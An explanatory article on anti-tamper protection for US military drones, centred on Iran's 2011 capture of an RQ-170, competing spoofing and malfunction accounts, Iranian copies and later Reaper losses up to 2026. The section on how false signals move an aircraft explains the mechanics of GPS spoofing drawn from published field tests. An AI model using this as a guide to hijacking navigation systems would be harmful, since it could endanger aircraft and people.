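# Anti-tamper protection and the capture of advanced US military drones

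## What is anti-tamper protection, and what can an adversary gain from a captured drone?

Anti-tamper is engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical technology in a weapon by someone with physical access to it. The United States applies it to aircraft, missiles and other equipment because some of that equipment reaches people who may try to exploit it. For example, an aircraft may crash across a border, or a foreign buyer may open a component it agreed to leave sealed. Here, "capture" means an adversary gaining physical possession of a system, whole or in pieces, whatever the cause.

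The best-known recent cases involve drones. In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance aircraft that the US Air Force flew for the CIA, as NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* recounts. Fifteen years later Iran's Revolutionary Guard recovered a US Navy underwater drone, a 19-foot Dive-LD made by Anduril, after it malfunctioned near the Strait of Hormuz. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, which relays a Reuters report of September 2026, says an Iranian embassy promised an "unboxing ceremony" by the country's reverse engineers.

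### "Prevent or delay"

The Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), governs anti-tamper protection. In August 2026 it was still on *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, with a last change dated December 2020. The directive defines anti-tamper as systems engineering intended to "prevent or delay exploitation of CPI" in US defense systems, including exported versions. CPI, or critical program information, is roughly the parts of a weapon whose compromise would cause the US to lose a military advantage. The engineering should impede the development of countermeasures, the unintended transfer of technology, and the alteration of a system due to reverse engineering, which means working out how a system is built and behaves by examining a specimen.

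Anti-tamper protection may only delay an adversary, who can spend months examining a captured drone and bring in whatever specialists he likes. In *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, Huber and Scott (1999) accept that no technique is foolproof and measure protection in years gained. For a program that spends $50 million in total on research, development and testing, they doubt that five years of protection is worth $10 million. They see a much stronger case for spending the same amount to gain ten years in a program with a larger budget. Delay has little value, they add, for a custom microprocessor that commercial chips will overtake in three to five years anyway.

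Anti-tamper protection therefore works if it delays the captor until the findings are no longer useful, and the delay needed depends on how fast the owner changes the weapon. Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian Defense Ministry institution whose staff take apart Russian drones. They estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, and that Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three. At that pace, even a few extra months of analysis could leave the captor with findings about an outdated version. An owner who leaves a design unchanged for twenty years gains much less from the same delay.

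### Four things a captor can gain

A countermeasure is a tactic or device that defeats a system, designed from knowledge of how the system works. The Ukrainian researchers want to develop countermeasures to Russian drones. In a Geran attack drone, they recently found a small sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, and they suspect that it could keep the drone on course when Ukraine jams its satellite navigation. They had not yet confirmed this, and having the sensor does not yet give them a way to defeat it. Huber and Scott imagine an American case in which a "Banshee", an uncrewed combat aircraft, goes down on a deep strike mission, probably from engine failure. Most of the nose is wrecked, but a weapons-bay door hangs open and an air-to-air missile lies on the ground undamaged. Algorithms stored in the missile's processor let it resist the enemy's jammers. If the enemy can extract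 them, it can update its jammers with little need for the aircraft itself, endangering the air superiority of the past few days.

Most people think first of copying, which is officially called unintended technology transfer. In the clearest recent drone example, the US reportedly did the copying. American forces in the Middle East now field an attack drone called LUCAS, which costs about $35,000. Ynetnews' *US deploys first suicide-drone fleet, reportedly reverse-engineered from captured Iranian models* cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that LUCAS's makers worked from Iran's Shahed-136. US Central Command confirmed the deployment, but the account of the drone's origin comes from the newspaper. In older cases, adversaries copied American weapons. Huber and Scott recall that the Soviet Union acquired the technology of the American AIM-9 missile in the 1950s and soon had a clone, which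 NATO called the Atoll.

A copier may also improve on the original. According to Huber and Scott, a German pilot got lost in bad weather in 1915 and came down behind French lines with Anthony Fokker's new gear for firing a machine gun through a spinning propeller. The Allies copied the gear, improved it, and regained parity in the air. But a copy can also look like the original without matching its capabilities. Iran's Shahed-171 closely resembles the RQ-170, yet UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* (2026) reports that experts have long doubted that Iran reproduced the sensors, electronics or stealth.

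In a hypothetical case of alteration, a captor recovers a surveillance drone in flyable condition, works out how its flight computer accepts new software, and loads his own to control the aircraft. In another, a country that legally bought the drone removes a limit that the US built into the export version. The first case is also an example of repurposing, which means putting a captured system, or part of it, to the captor's own use. Repurposing does not require alteration, since a captor can bolt a salvaged engine or camera onto something else without understanding it deeply.

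The directive's definition leaves out a fourth gain, the data left on board. A captured drone may hold recorded imagery, a planned route or cryptographic keys in its memory, and even its components can provide useful information. Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone brought down over Kyiv Oblast in August 2026. According to Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026), the wreck held nearly 100 non-Russian components. Twelve had markings that showed when they were made, and seven of those dated from 2026, including a diode marked 2607, for the seventh week of that year. These findings show that Russia was still getting new Western parts despite sanctions, although they don't help anyone jam or copy a Geran-4. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5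 were manufactured* (2026) reports that Russia tries to conceal the markings on its components.

### Critical program information

Anti-tamper protects critical program information (CPI). The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), an instruction that accompanies the directive, defines CPI as US "capability elements" that contribute to the warfighter's technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine American military preeminence. CPI can include software algorithms and specific hardware in the weapon itself or in training and maintenance equipment.

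Despite its name, critical program information (CPI) "is not a category of information," according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who run weapons programs. The guide adds that some programs have no CPI. It excludes waypoints, target locations, cryptographic solutions and unmodified commercial parts from the term. Much of the data left on a captured drone is therefore not CPI, even though a captor might want it. Other disciplines, such as communications security and operations security, protect that data.

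CPI need not be classified either. Its definition is based on military advantage and doesn't mention secrecy markings. Under the instruction, officials first identify CPI and then separately assess whether to classify it. A production process that only one American contractor has mastered could therefore count as CPI whether or not it is classified. This distinction matters when officials comment on a loss. The Navy offered reassurance that the Dive-LD had "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment", but some unclassified part of the vehicle could still have given the US an advantage worth protecting.

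Deciding what counts as CPI takes judgment. The previous definition, from 2008, was longer and covered anything that would let an adversary "defeat, counter, copy, or reverse engineer" a capability, as FAS's *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD* noted at the time. Donatelli's 2013 conference slides set that definition next to Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". In 2022, under the newer wording, Pentagon slides by Woods still recorded a complaint from the defense industry's association that the department had multiple definitions of CPI. According to DAU, identifying CPI triggers anti-tamper work, so a program that finds none in its drone has nothing for anti-tamper to protect.

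### Staying up, breaking up and holding out

People often run together three separate properties of a drone when they ask how "secure" it is.

A drone's secrets can stay protected in three ways. First, the enemy may fail to bring it down; stealth, altitude and resistance to electronic attack all help with this. Second, the enemy may fail to recover it intact because it breaks up, sinks in deep water, or is retrieved first by its owner. *US Air Force completes recovery operation of crashed MQ-9 drone* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reports that American and South Korean forces worked together to retrieve a US MQ-9 Reaper that crashed off South Korea's west coast in November 2025. Third, an enemy who recovers the drone may fail to extract its secrets. Anti-tamper protection is mainly concerned with this third case, although components that destroy themselves, one of the techniques Huber and Scott list,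 also help ensure that nothing is recovered intact.

A drone can have any of these without the others. The RQ-170's stealth could help it only while it was flying. On the ground, Iranian engineers could examine its radar-absorbing coating, so stealth also makes an aircraft more valuable to capture. A hard crash isn't much of a safeguard either. The date codes on the Geran-4's chips were still legible after it was shot down, and one of the newer Geran-5s, according to UA.News, came down almost whole in a Ukrainian field. Huber and Scott advise assuming compromise in most cases.

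### Flying without a crew

A military drone is one part of a larger system. *MQ-9 Reaper*, published by the U.S. Air Force, lists the system's parts as the aircraft, a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment and the crews who operate and maintain them. A launch crew near the runway flies the aircraft over a direct radio link, which works only within line of sight. Once the aircraft has climbed, they hand it over to a second crew in the United States, who fly it by satellite, according to an account from the Air Force Reserve Command. These radio connections make up the data link.

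The aircraft finds its position mostly by satellite navigation such as GPS. The signals are faint by the time they arrive, and an enemy can drown them out (jamming) or send false ones so that the receiver computes a wrong position (spoofing). Inertial navigation is a second source. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point to estimate the current position. This method needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam, but the estimate drifts as small errors accumulate. The onboard computer also makes the rapid corrections that keep the aircraft steady. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is an uncrewed aircraft and how does it actually fly* gives this as one reason a drone can fly smoothly while its operator does very little.

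When a drone loses its data link, it follows a preprogrammed lost-link procedure. It usually flies in circles or returns to base until the link comes back, according to *How drones are controlled* (Cuadra and Whitlock, 2014). If the link never comes back, the drone crashes when it runs out of fuel. Cuadra and Whitlock call lost links a prevalent cause of catastrophic failure.

Capture is a bigger problem for drones than for crewed aircraft. A pilot who loses radio contact can still navigate by sight and with a map. Cantwell, writing in an Air University journal about the RQ-4D, a large surveillance drone, says it can land itself and abort an approach it detects is unsafe, but has no automated awareness of borders, threats or fuel. It needs a link to a human for those, and without one it could well land intact in the wrong country. There is also nobody on board to destroy the equipment. And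 commanders can send a drone where they would hesitate to send a pilot, which raises what the Pentagon calls exposure, the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the item. Reapers, which cost roughly $16 million each, have been lost repeatedly, and Ynetnews mentions the Houthis in Yemen among those who have shot them down.

### What a test can show

Anyone with the right instruments can measure a drone's speed, altitude, range and endurance in a test. If the aircraft falls short, the contractor, the program office and the Air Force all see the same result the same day.

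Capture resistance, meaning how well a drone withstands exploitation by someone who already holds it, has no such number. Protection does not change how a drone flies, so its quality becomes apparent only when a skilled attacker examines the hardware. What he finds depends on his ability, tools and patience. Directive 5200.47E calls for evaluations by people independent of the program, but a team's failure to break in shows only that it could not do so in the time it had. A foreign laboratory with more time or several specimens may do better.

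Outsiders can check very little of this. Huber and Scott explain that the US acknowledges using anti-tamper techniques but withholds the details, because knowing which technique protects a part helps an adversary defeat it. After a capture, those who talk most freely have a stake in what people believe. Iran benefits from claiming an engineering success, while the Navy and Anduril benefit from calling a lost vehicle unimportant. A captor that did get past the protection might prefer to say nothing, so silence is weak evidence that it failed.

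A drone's flight performance is easy to see and its tamper protection is not, which gives performance an advantage when people divide up a budget. Does the US invest less in preventing adversaries from extracting secrets from captured drones than in making drones fly well? If so, is that neglect, or a reasonable choice about aircraft it expects to lose? Some of these drones, including LUCAS, already rely on artificial intelligence to reach their targets. What can we infer from the record of captured drones about how well the US will protect the AI models in its fielded systems?

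## How did Iran get hold of the RQ-170 in 2011?

At the start of December 2011, American operators lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, and it came down near Kashmar, a city in northeastern Iran about 140 miles from the Afghan border. Both governments agree that Iran ended up with the aircraft, but they disagree about why it came down. An unnamed Iranian engineer says that Iranian specialists jammed its radio links and then used false navigation signals to make it land. US officials say that it malfunctioned. Neither government has published flight data or an accident report that might show which account is correct.

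### The loss and the first statements

According to *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (Martinez, 2011), the RQ-170 is an unarmed Lockheed Martin drone that the Air Force first acknowledged in 2010. The US reportedly used one to keep watch during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort* (Shane and Sanger, 2011) reported that the lost drone was part of an American effort to collect intelligence on Iran's suspected nuclear sites.

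In the first American account, on 5 December, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan said that the drone had been flying over the west of that country when its operators lost control. The next day, US officials told ABC News that it had been on a CIA mission and that it was unclear exactly where it had been flying. Pentagon spokesmen called the loss an accident, and Captain John Kirby ruled out "hostile activity of any kind". The simpler explanation is that the drone was already over Iran when its operators lost it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports that Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said on 13 December that the drone campaign over Iran would "absolutely" continue. However, a drone that lost contact over Afghanistan could have flown on alone for another 140 miles.

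US officials knew immediately that the drone had gone down in eastern Iran, and at first believed that Iran had not noticed. Fox News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says they considered sending American commandos from Afghanistan or allied agents already inside Iran to retrieve it, sending a team to blow up what was left of it, or bombing it from the air. They rejected all three options because Iran might discover the operation and call it an act of war. According to a second Fox News report, some also argued that Iran might never find the wreck in such a remote area.

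Iran found the drone and showed it on state television on 8 December. Iranian officials had reportedly claimed at first that their forces shot it down, but the Associated Press described the aircraft on television as "nearly intact". It had a dent in the left wing, and anti-American banners hid its underside and landing gear. One US official later claimed that it had broken into three pieces and that the Iranians had put it back together for the cameras, but no outsider has been able to check this.

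On 12 December a reporter asked President Obama whether Iran could weaken American security by studying the drone. He declined to discuss classified matters but said "we have asked for it back", according to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki of Iraq* (2011). This was his administration's first public confirmation that Iran had the aircraft, as Naharnet's *Obama Demands Iran Return Downed U.S. Drone* reported. Iran refused to return the drone.

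### The Iranian engineer's account

Three days later, the Christian Science Monitor published the most detailed version of the Iranian case. Its source, an engineer on one of the teams studying the captured aircraft, said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. Because the autopilot was flying the drone, they never had to break into the control link. He also said that the banners hid damage to the underside, which occurred on touchdown because the altitudes of the landing site and the home base differed by a few metres.

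Some evidence supports his account. He said Iran developed the technique by studying simpler American drones that it had captured or shot down earlier. In September 2011, before the RQ-170 was lost, an Iranian general in charge of electronic warfare had told the Fars news agency that Iran could feed a GPS-guided missile false information and change its path, so Iran did not invent the claim in December to explain a lucky find. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that redirecting a drone this way was "certainly possible", if not easy.

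But a claim to have a capability is not evidence that anyone used it. The engineer is anonymous, his government had good reason to advertise a success, and the article does not state that he helped bring the drone down. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the story but thought it a fair warning, since American drones had looked so effective partly because they had not yet faced an enemy skilled in electronic attack. David Cenciotti, who edits the military aviation site The Aviationist, wrote in its *Infographic* (2011) that it was strange for a proud insider to describe the whole operation in public, because doing so would help the Americans stop it from working again.

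### How false signals move an aircraft

A GPS receiver finds its position by measuring how long satellite signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts a known code together with the time. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the receiver can convert each delay into a distance. With distances to four satellites, it can calculate its position and correct its clock. Anyone who broadcasts copies of those codes with slightly different delays can therefore make the receiver compute a position they choose. Changing one delay by a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

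Poorly matched copies of the satellite signals would make the computed position jump, which might reveal the attack. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, describe a transmitter that avoids this. It receives the real signals and broadcasts copies that match them to within a few metres at the target's antenna, at first too weakly to have any effect. It then raises the power until the copies are slightly stronger than the originals and the receiver begins to track them. Finally, it shifts the timing of the copies away from the real signals, and the computed position moves with them. The team considers a receiver completely captured once each copy is either offset from the original by two microseconds (about 600 metres) or at least ten times as powerful.

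The attacker diverts the drone by sending false position signals, without sending any steering commands. An autopilot steers to make the computed position match the planned one, so a false shift in one direction causes a real movement in the other. If false signals place a drone ten miles east of its true position as it flies home, the autopilot will take it to a point ten miles west of its base. For the RQ-170 to land near Kashmar while its computer placed it at a base in Afghanistan, the error had to be as large as the distance between the two, which is at least 140 miles.

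### Why the RQ-170 should have been a harder target

The codes in civilian GPS signals are public, so anyone can copy them. Military signals carry an encrypted code, and an attacker without the key cannot produce a convincing imitation. Shepard and colleagues say that the CIA's drone should have been using the military signals, and they call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". They add that if the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian signals whenever it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civilian ones. Some experts have guessed that this is what happened, but no public evidence shows whether the drone was programmed that way.

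Todd Humphreys, who directs the University of Texas laboratory behind *Drone Hack*, had held a different view six months earlier. Roberts's *GPS at risk from terrorists, rogue nations, and $50 jammers, expert warns* (2015), a repost of a February 2012 Fox News article, reports that Humphreys believed the RQ-170 had only a civilian receiver and that simple jamming had caused it to enter a landing mode. Although he was a leading specialist, he was guessing about what the aircraft carried.

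Inertial navigation is another obstacle to spoofing, because false radio signals cannot alter its measurements. American aeronautical engineers objected at the time that the RQ-170 steered mainly by its inertial system, with GPS secondary. Cenciotti makes a similar point. Even some GPS-guided bombs carry simple inertial sensors as a defence against false signals, so it would be odd if a valuable stealth drone had none.

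An attacker can sometimes get past this defence because designers usually rely on GPS to correct the drift in inertial estimates. Humphreys explained to Charette (2012), in *Drones and GPS Spoofing Redux*, that a false position can still mislead a drone if it moves more slowly than the sensors drift. This does little to support Iran's account, though. A good inertial system on a large aircraft drifts by roughly a mile an hour. The RQ-170's drift rate is secret, but at a similar rate an attacker would need more than five days to build up an error of 140 miles. Iran would instead have needed a large, sudden error and a navigation computer that accepted it despite conflicting inertial data.

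Cenciotti's main objection is that an RQ-170 that loses its link does not land itself at its home base, because wind, traffic and other variables make that too risky. He says it circles until the link comes back or the fuel runs out. The crew near the runway normally flies the landing, since the delay on a satellite link is too long for the last moments of a flight. If he is right, the engineer's account fails, because the drone would not have landed itself even if it had been tricked into thinking it was home. However, Cenciotti cites no document for this secret aircraft's procedure, and at least one other large drone, the RQ-4D, can land itself.

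The engineer's explanation of the damage is at least physically reasonable. An aircraft has to slow its descent just before touchdown, so an automatic landing system needs to know the height of the ground. If the computed altitude is a few metres too high, the aircraft hits the ground while still descending quickly. If it is a few metres too low, the aircraft levels off in the air, loses speed and drops. Either way, the underside takes the impact. But in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), Cenciotti points out that the drone would also have been following a heading and an approach path meant for a different runway, past obstacles that its flight plan didn't include. He found it hard to believe that it landed this way with only minor damage.

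### The Texas field tests

The capture made Humphreys and his students curious, and six months later they tried spoofing a drone of their own. At the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, they took a Hornet Mini to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The Hornet Mini is a small helicopter drone of a kind police forces use, about five feet long and weighing about ten pounds. They set up their transmitter on a hilltop about 620 metres away. A ground controller told the drone to hover at about 60 feet, and it held its position automatically. The team switched on the false signals, which captured the drone's receiver at once. When those signals indicated that the drone was drifting one way, the autopilot flew it the other way to compensate.

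The team also controlled the drone's height indirectly. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS altitude, but its software still used vertical speed from GPS to predict the next altimeter reading. In the last three demonstrations, the team sent signals indicating that the drone was rising, and the autopilot flew it down toward the desert floor. A safety pilot stood by to take over and prevented a crash (Wesson and Humphreys, 2013, *Hacking Drones*). A design that seems not to depend on GPS for a measurement may therefore still depend on it, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the RQ-170's inertial system.

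Across its tests at White Sands and the university, the team achieved short-term control of a drone in three dimensions. They found that crashing a drone is not difficult but steering it precisely is, because the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will respond. In 2014, Kerns and others proposed a way to steer a moving drone, based on a simplified model of how it flies. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could each build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year, so Iran could well have had people capable of it.

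None of this shows that Iran spoofed an RQ-170's GPS. The Hornet Mini relied on civilian signals and hovered at a known spot in view of its attackers. According to its manufacturer, its mode for flying without GPS was also switched off (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, 2012). Iran would have had to track an aircraft designed to be hard to track, and defeat or bypass the encrypted signals it was probably using. Iran is also supposed to have landed the RQ-170 nearly whole, whereas the Texas team showed only that it could briefly push a drone off its position.

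### The malfunction account

A senior US official called the engineer's claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011). But the officials who blamed a malfunction did not say what had malfunctioned, and the Christian Science Monitor noted that they could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted both governments' accounts in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* (2011). He had assumed that strong encryption protected the control link, so a takeover would mean a serious design failure. A simple malfunction also made little sense to him, because the drone's fail-safe mechanisms should have brought it home.

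Fail-safe mechanisms sometimes fail, however. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, lost contact with its operators in Maryland because of what investigators called a "software issue". It was programmed to return to base but did not. Instead it flew straight and level into the restricted airspace around Washington, and the operators needed half an hour to regain control. Wesson and Humphreys use the incident as a warning about civilian drones, but a similar failure near the Afghan border could also have carried an RQ-170 far into Iran without any Iranian involvement.

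An aircraft in that state eventually runs out of fuel. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at the aviation website Flight Global, told Fox News that this was "entirely possible". A flying wing can glide without its engine. If the flight computer still had power to keep it level, a shallow descent onto open ground might have crushed the underside and left the rest in good shape. Cenciotti suggests that a parachute may have softened the fall, because he noticed an unexplained hatch on top of the aircraft, but he admits that this is speculation.

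Iran may also have jammed the link and done nothing more. Reports at the time said that Iran had bought the Avtobaza, a truck-mounted Russian electronic warfare system, which Trimble thought was well suited to attacking a drone's communications. If Iran only jammed the link, both governments would be partly right, since Iran would have caused the loss of contact and the drone would then have failed to return home by itself. Cenciotti leans toward Iranian involvement because Iran was able to find the aircraft, but this is weak evidence, since people on the ground can come across a drone lying in the open whatever brought it there.

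A spoofed landing looks like the least likely explanation, although the public evidence does not exclude it. Iran would have had to jam the link, get around the encrypted signals and create an error of at least 140 miles that the navigation computer accepted, and the drone would have needed a landing routine that it may not have had. A technical failure, with or without jamming, requires far fewer assumptions and explains a damaged underside just as well. Whether Iran jammed the link is harder to judge, because the aircraft could have ended up in the same place and condition either way. The banners hid the landing gear, so we cannot tell whether the wheels were down, which would suggest a deliberate landing, or up, which would suggest an uncontrolled descent.

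### An aircraft that Iran could recover

For anti-tamper protection, why the drone came down matters less than its condition on the ground. In all of these accounts, the RQ-170 landed in a condition that let Iranian forces collect it. Even if the American official was right that it broke up, they had three large pieces to study.

No public evidence shows that the drone had a self-destruct device, or that one worked. The engineer said that the Revolutionary Guards who recovered the drone knew it might be rigged to destroy itself, but "were so excited they could not stay away". American officials discussed sending commandos or bombers to destroy it, which suggests that it had not destroyed itself and that they could not destroy it by remote command. Perhaps such a command existed but could not be sent after the link was lost.

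A smaller device could still have erased the drone's memory or burned out a few chips, and the damage would not have been visible on television. On the day Obama asked for the aircraft back, Iranian television reported that experts were in the final stages of recovering its data. If the drone had erased that data on the way down, the experts would have had little to recover.

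## What have captors got out of the RQ-170 and other captured drones?

Iran has built a family of drones that look like the RQ-170, and at least one of them has flown into another country's airspace. Iran also claims to have read the captured aircraft's memory, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this. There is less evidence of what captors gained from later captures, partly because many of those drones were in pieces when captors got them.

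Each kind of gain leaves different evidence. Propaganda requires no technical success. A photograph is enough to show that a captor has copied a drone's shape, but someone has to see the copy do what the original does to show that its function has been copied too. A countermeasure may stay hidden until the captor uses it, and even then outsiders can rarely tell whether the idea came from a captured drone. Usually only the original owner can check whether extracted data is genuine, and owners seldom comment.

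### Copies of the RQ-170

On 11 May 2014, 29 months after the capture, Iran displayed a full-size copy next to the original and called it the Shahed-171 Simorgh. The Aviationist (2026) describes the designs that followed. In October 2016 the Revolutionary Guards released photographs of the Shahed-191 Saegheh, an attack drone that they said could carry four precision-guided bombs. An Iranian defence analyst wrote on X in 2020 that the Saegheh is 60 percent of the RQ-170's size and that a third design, the Shahed-161, is 40 percent. He also listed piston-engined versions of both.

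Iran has built more than a few drones for display. A promotional video from November 2023 shows airframes coming out of moulds, workers fitting control surfaces to a line of them, and a technician connecting an external computer to a finished drone. Some of the drones have a jet engine and others have a rear propeller. The video also shows strikes on ground targets, which some sources place in Syria and Iraq. The Aviationist identifies the drones as Shahed-171s but notes that they look fairly small, so they may be the scaled-down versions.

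The best independent evidence comes from Israel. On 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered northern Israel from Syria. The Israeli military collected the wreckage and said the design derived from the RQ-170. Two months later it said the drone had been carrying explosives. Israel had an interest in making the intrusion look dangerous, so the claim about explosives deserves some caution. The resemblance to the RQ-170 is easier to accept, since the footage Israel released shows the flying-wing shape.

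The copies of the RQ-170 that Iran has shown in action are attack drones, whereas the original only carried out surveillance, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are as stealthy. According to The Aviationist, their moulded bodies may be fibreglass, which radar waves pass through easily, so a radar could detect the engine and electronics inside unless Iran has shielded them. A spinning propeller also reflects radar. Iran could not simply shrink the original's radar-absorbing coating along with the airframe, because the coating's thickness has to suit the wavelengths of the enemy's radar, which are the same whatever the size of the drone. In 2018, the Israeli military said that it had detected one of the copies early and tracked it until a helicopter attacked it.

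The shape of Iran's copies is limited evidence of what Iran learned from the captured RQ-170. Photographs of the RQ-170 had circulated since 2009, two years before the capture, so Iran could have built a drone with a similar outline without capturing one. The captured drone gave Iran's engineers exact dimensions, the internal structure and samples of the materials, and may also have given them the flight-control software. A flying wing has no tail to keep it pointing forward, so Iran's copies need software that constantly corrects their course. Iran might have extracted that software or written its own, and a video of the copies in flight would look the same either way.

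The most recent sighting of a copy is also uncertain. On 2 April 2026 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, published a video of an airstrike on a flying-wing drone parked on the ground in Iran. UNN identifies the drone as a Shahed-171, but The Aviationist says it could be either a Shahed-171 or a Saegheh, and suspects that the targets were decoys. An air-defence launcher in the same video explodes without the visible secondary blasts that missile fuel and warheads would normally cause. If the drone was also a decoy, Iran could have built it by copying the RQ-170's shape without any of its technology.

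### The data in its memory

Iran's claims about the RQ-170's memory became more specific over time. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, listed dates on which the drone had supposedly gone to California for technical work and then to Kandahar in Afghanistan. He also said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before the American raid. The last claim proves little, because newspapers had already linked the RQ-170 to bin Laden. The maintenance dates would have been harder to invent convincingly, but the US has not publicly confirmed them.

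In February 2013 Iranian media showed black-and-white aerial footage that they said came from the drone's cameras, including views of the area around Kandahar airfield. The Aviationist accepts that Iran retrieved the footage from the aircraft, but NDTV notes that nobody has conclusively established where it came from. Iran might have had another source, since militants in Iraq had intercepted unencrypted video from American Predator drones a few years earlier.

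If the footage is genuine, the RQ-170 was carrying recordings that Iran could read. That would be a security failure, because old footage can reveal what the Americans were watching and how closely. The footage would not show that Iran had extracted critical program information, such as the software that processes the sensor data, because Iran could play back a recording without learning how to build the camera.

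There is no public sign of a countermeasure based on the RQ-170. American officials acknowledged in 2011 that its coatings, electronics and radar signature could offer clues to detecting stealth aircraft, and NDTV says the F-35 fighter uses similar technologies. But the US kept flying the RQ-170. Pentagon documents leaked in 2023 recorded nine reconnaissance missions over the Black Sea since September 2022, according to The Aviationist. American commanders evidently still found the aircraft useful near Russian forces more than a decade after Iran obtained one. They may have modified it since, or kept it far enough from Russian radar that a partial compromise did not matter.

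### Other captures before 2026

In December 2012 the Guards announced they had captured a ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone that ships launch by catapult. State television showed an apparently undamaged airframe. The US Navy replied that none of its ScanEagles in the region was missing. Both statements could be true, because other countries fly the ScanEagle and the Navy had lost some in earlier years. In 2013 Iran presented a copy called the Yasir and gave one to a visiting Russian air force commander.

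The Yasir probably matches the ScanEagle's function more closely than the Shahed-171 matches the RQ-170's. The ScanEagle is essentially a light airframe with a small piston engine and a stabilised camera, and it does not depend on stealth. Iran had also been building simple reconnaissance drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. The quality of the Yasir's camera and data link is harder to judge from outside.

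Iran got much less out of the RQ-4 that it shot down near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019. The RQ-4 is a high-altitude surveillance drone with the wingspan of an airliner that cost well over $100 million. The United States confirmed the loss but denied that the drone had entered Iranian airspace. The next day Iran displayed torn sections of the airframe in Tehran. Experts could learn something about materials from such pieces, but Iran has not presented a recognisable copy. Iran did clearly show that its missiles could hit an expensive American aircraft.

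The Houthis in Yemen shot down nearly 20 MQ-9 Reapers between October 2023 and May 2025, according to *Iran bắn nổ UAV 30 triệu USD của Mỹ ở Hormuz*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. The condition of the wrecks varied widely. In photographs from May 2024, one Reaper lies on its belly in the desert with its tail broken off, the rest mostly whole and a hatch open. The Houthis have little industry for copying a Reaper, but Iran arms them and they could have passed parts to it. The resemblance between Iran's Shahed-149 and the Reaper does not prove that they did, because Iran presented that drone in 2021, before these losses.

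In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of a Reaper over the Black Sea, and the American operators brought it down in the water. US officials said the operators had erased sensitive software remotely before the crash. They still had a working data link and enough time to use it, whereas the RQ-170's operators had lost their link. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US officer, said the Reaper had probably broken up and sunk in several thousand feet of water. Russian vessels reached the site and reportedly collected small pieces. We have only the American account of what was erased, but Russia has not shown anything that contradicts it.

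### Reapers in the 2026 war

The war the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has put far more American drones within Iran's reach. According to An ninh Thủ đô, a Pentagon report to Congress listed 30 Reapers lost by 30 June, along with an MQ-4C Triton, a naval surveillance drone worth over $200 million. Daily Pakistan's *Iran unveils Downed US Drones with 'Elon Musk’s Starlink Gear'* cites a Washington Post count of at least 45 Reapers, about a quarter of the pre-war fleet. The Guards claim 55. The counts cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap, but even the lowest is higher than the number the Houthis shot down in a year and a half.

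Iran cannot have captured all of these in a useful state. In a video that the Guards released to support their claim of a 55th Reaper, a missile hits the drone from behind over the Strait of Hormuz and blows it into small pieces. Some of the drones fell into the sea. The US has also destroyed at least one downed drone. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes how a crew kept a Reaper gliding without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing, after which American forces destroyed it.

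In August 2026 Iranian state media showed footage of captured equipment in an underground facility. The most complete item was an Israeli Hermes 900 drone that had come down in March with its weapons. The Aviationist (2026) said it looked "quite intact". The evidence for a similarly complete Reaper is weaker. World Israel News' *Iran displays downed Israeli, US drones from war* (2026) reproduces a social media post claiming that Iran had recovered one largely intact, but Daily Pakistan mentions only parts of Reapers. The display reportedly also included the remains of C-130 transport planes that American troops had blown up after getting stuck during a rescue mission. The Aviationist could not immediately identify these in the images, which suggests that the troops destroyed them thoroughly.

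Iranian officials also said they had found Starlink satellite equipment on downed American drones. If this is true, Iran learned from the wrecks which commercial network the drones were using, and therefore which signals to jam. But Daily Pakistan reported that Iran was already trying to jam satellite communications early in the war, so it did not need a wreck to begin jamming.

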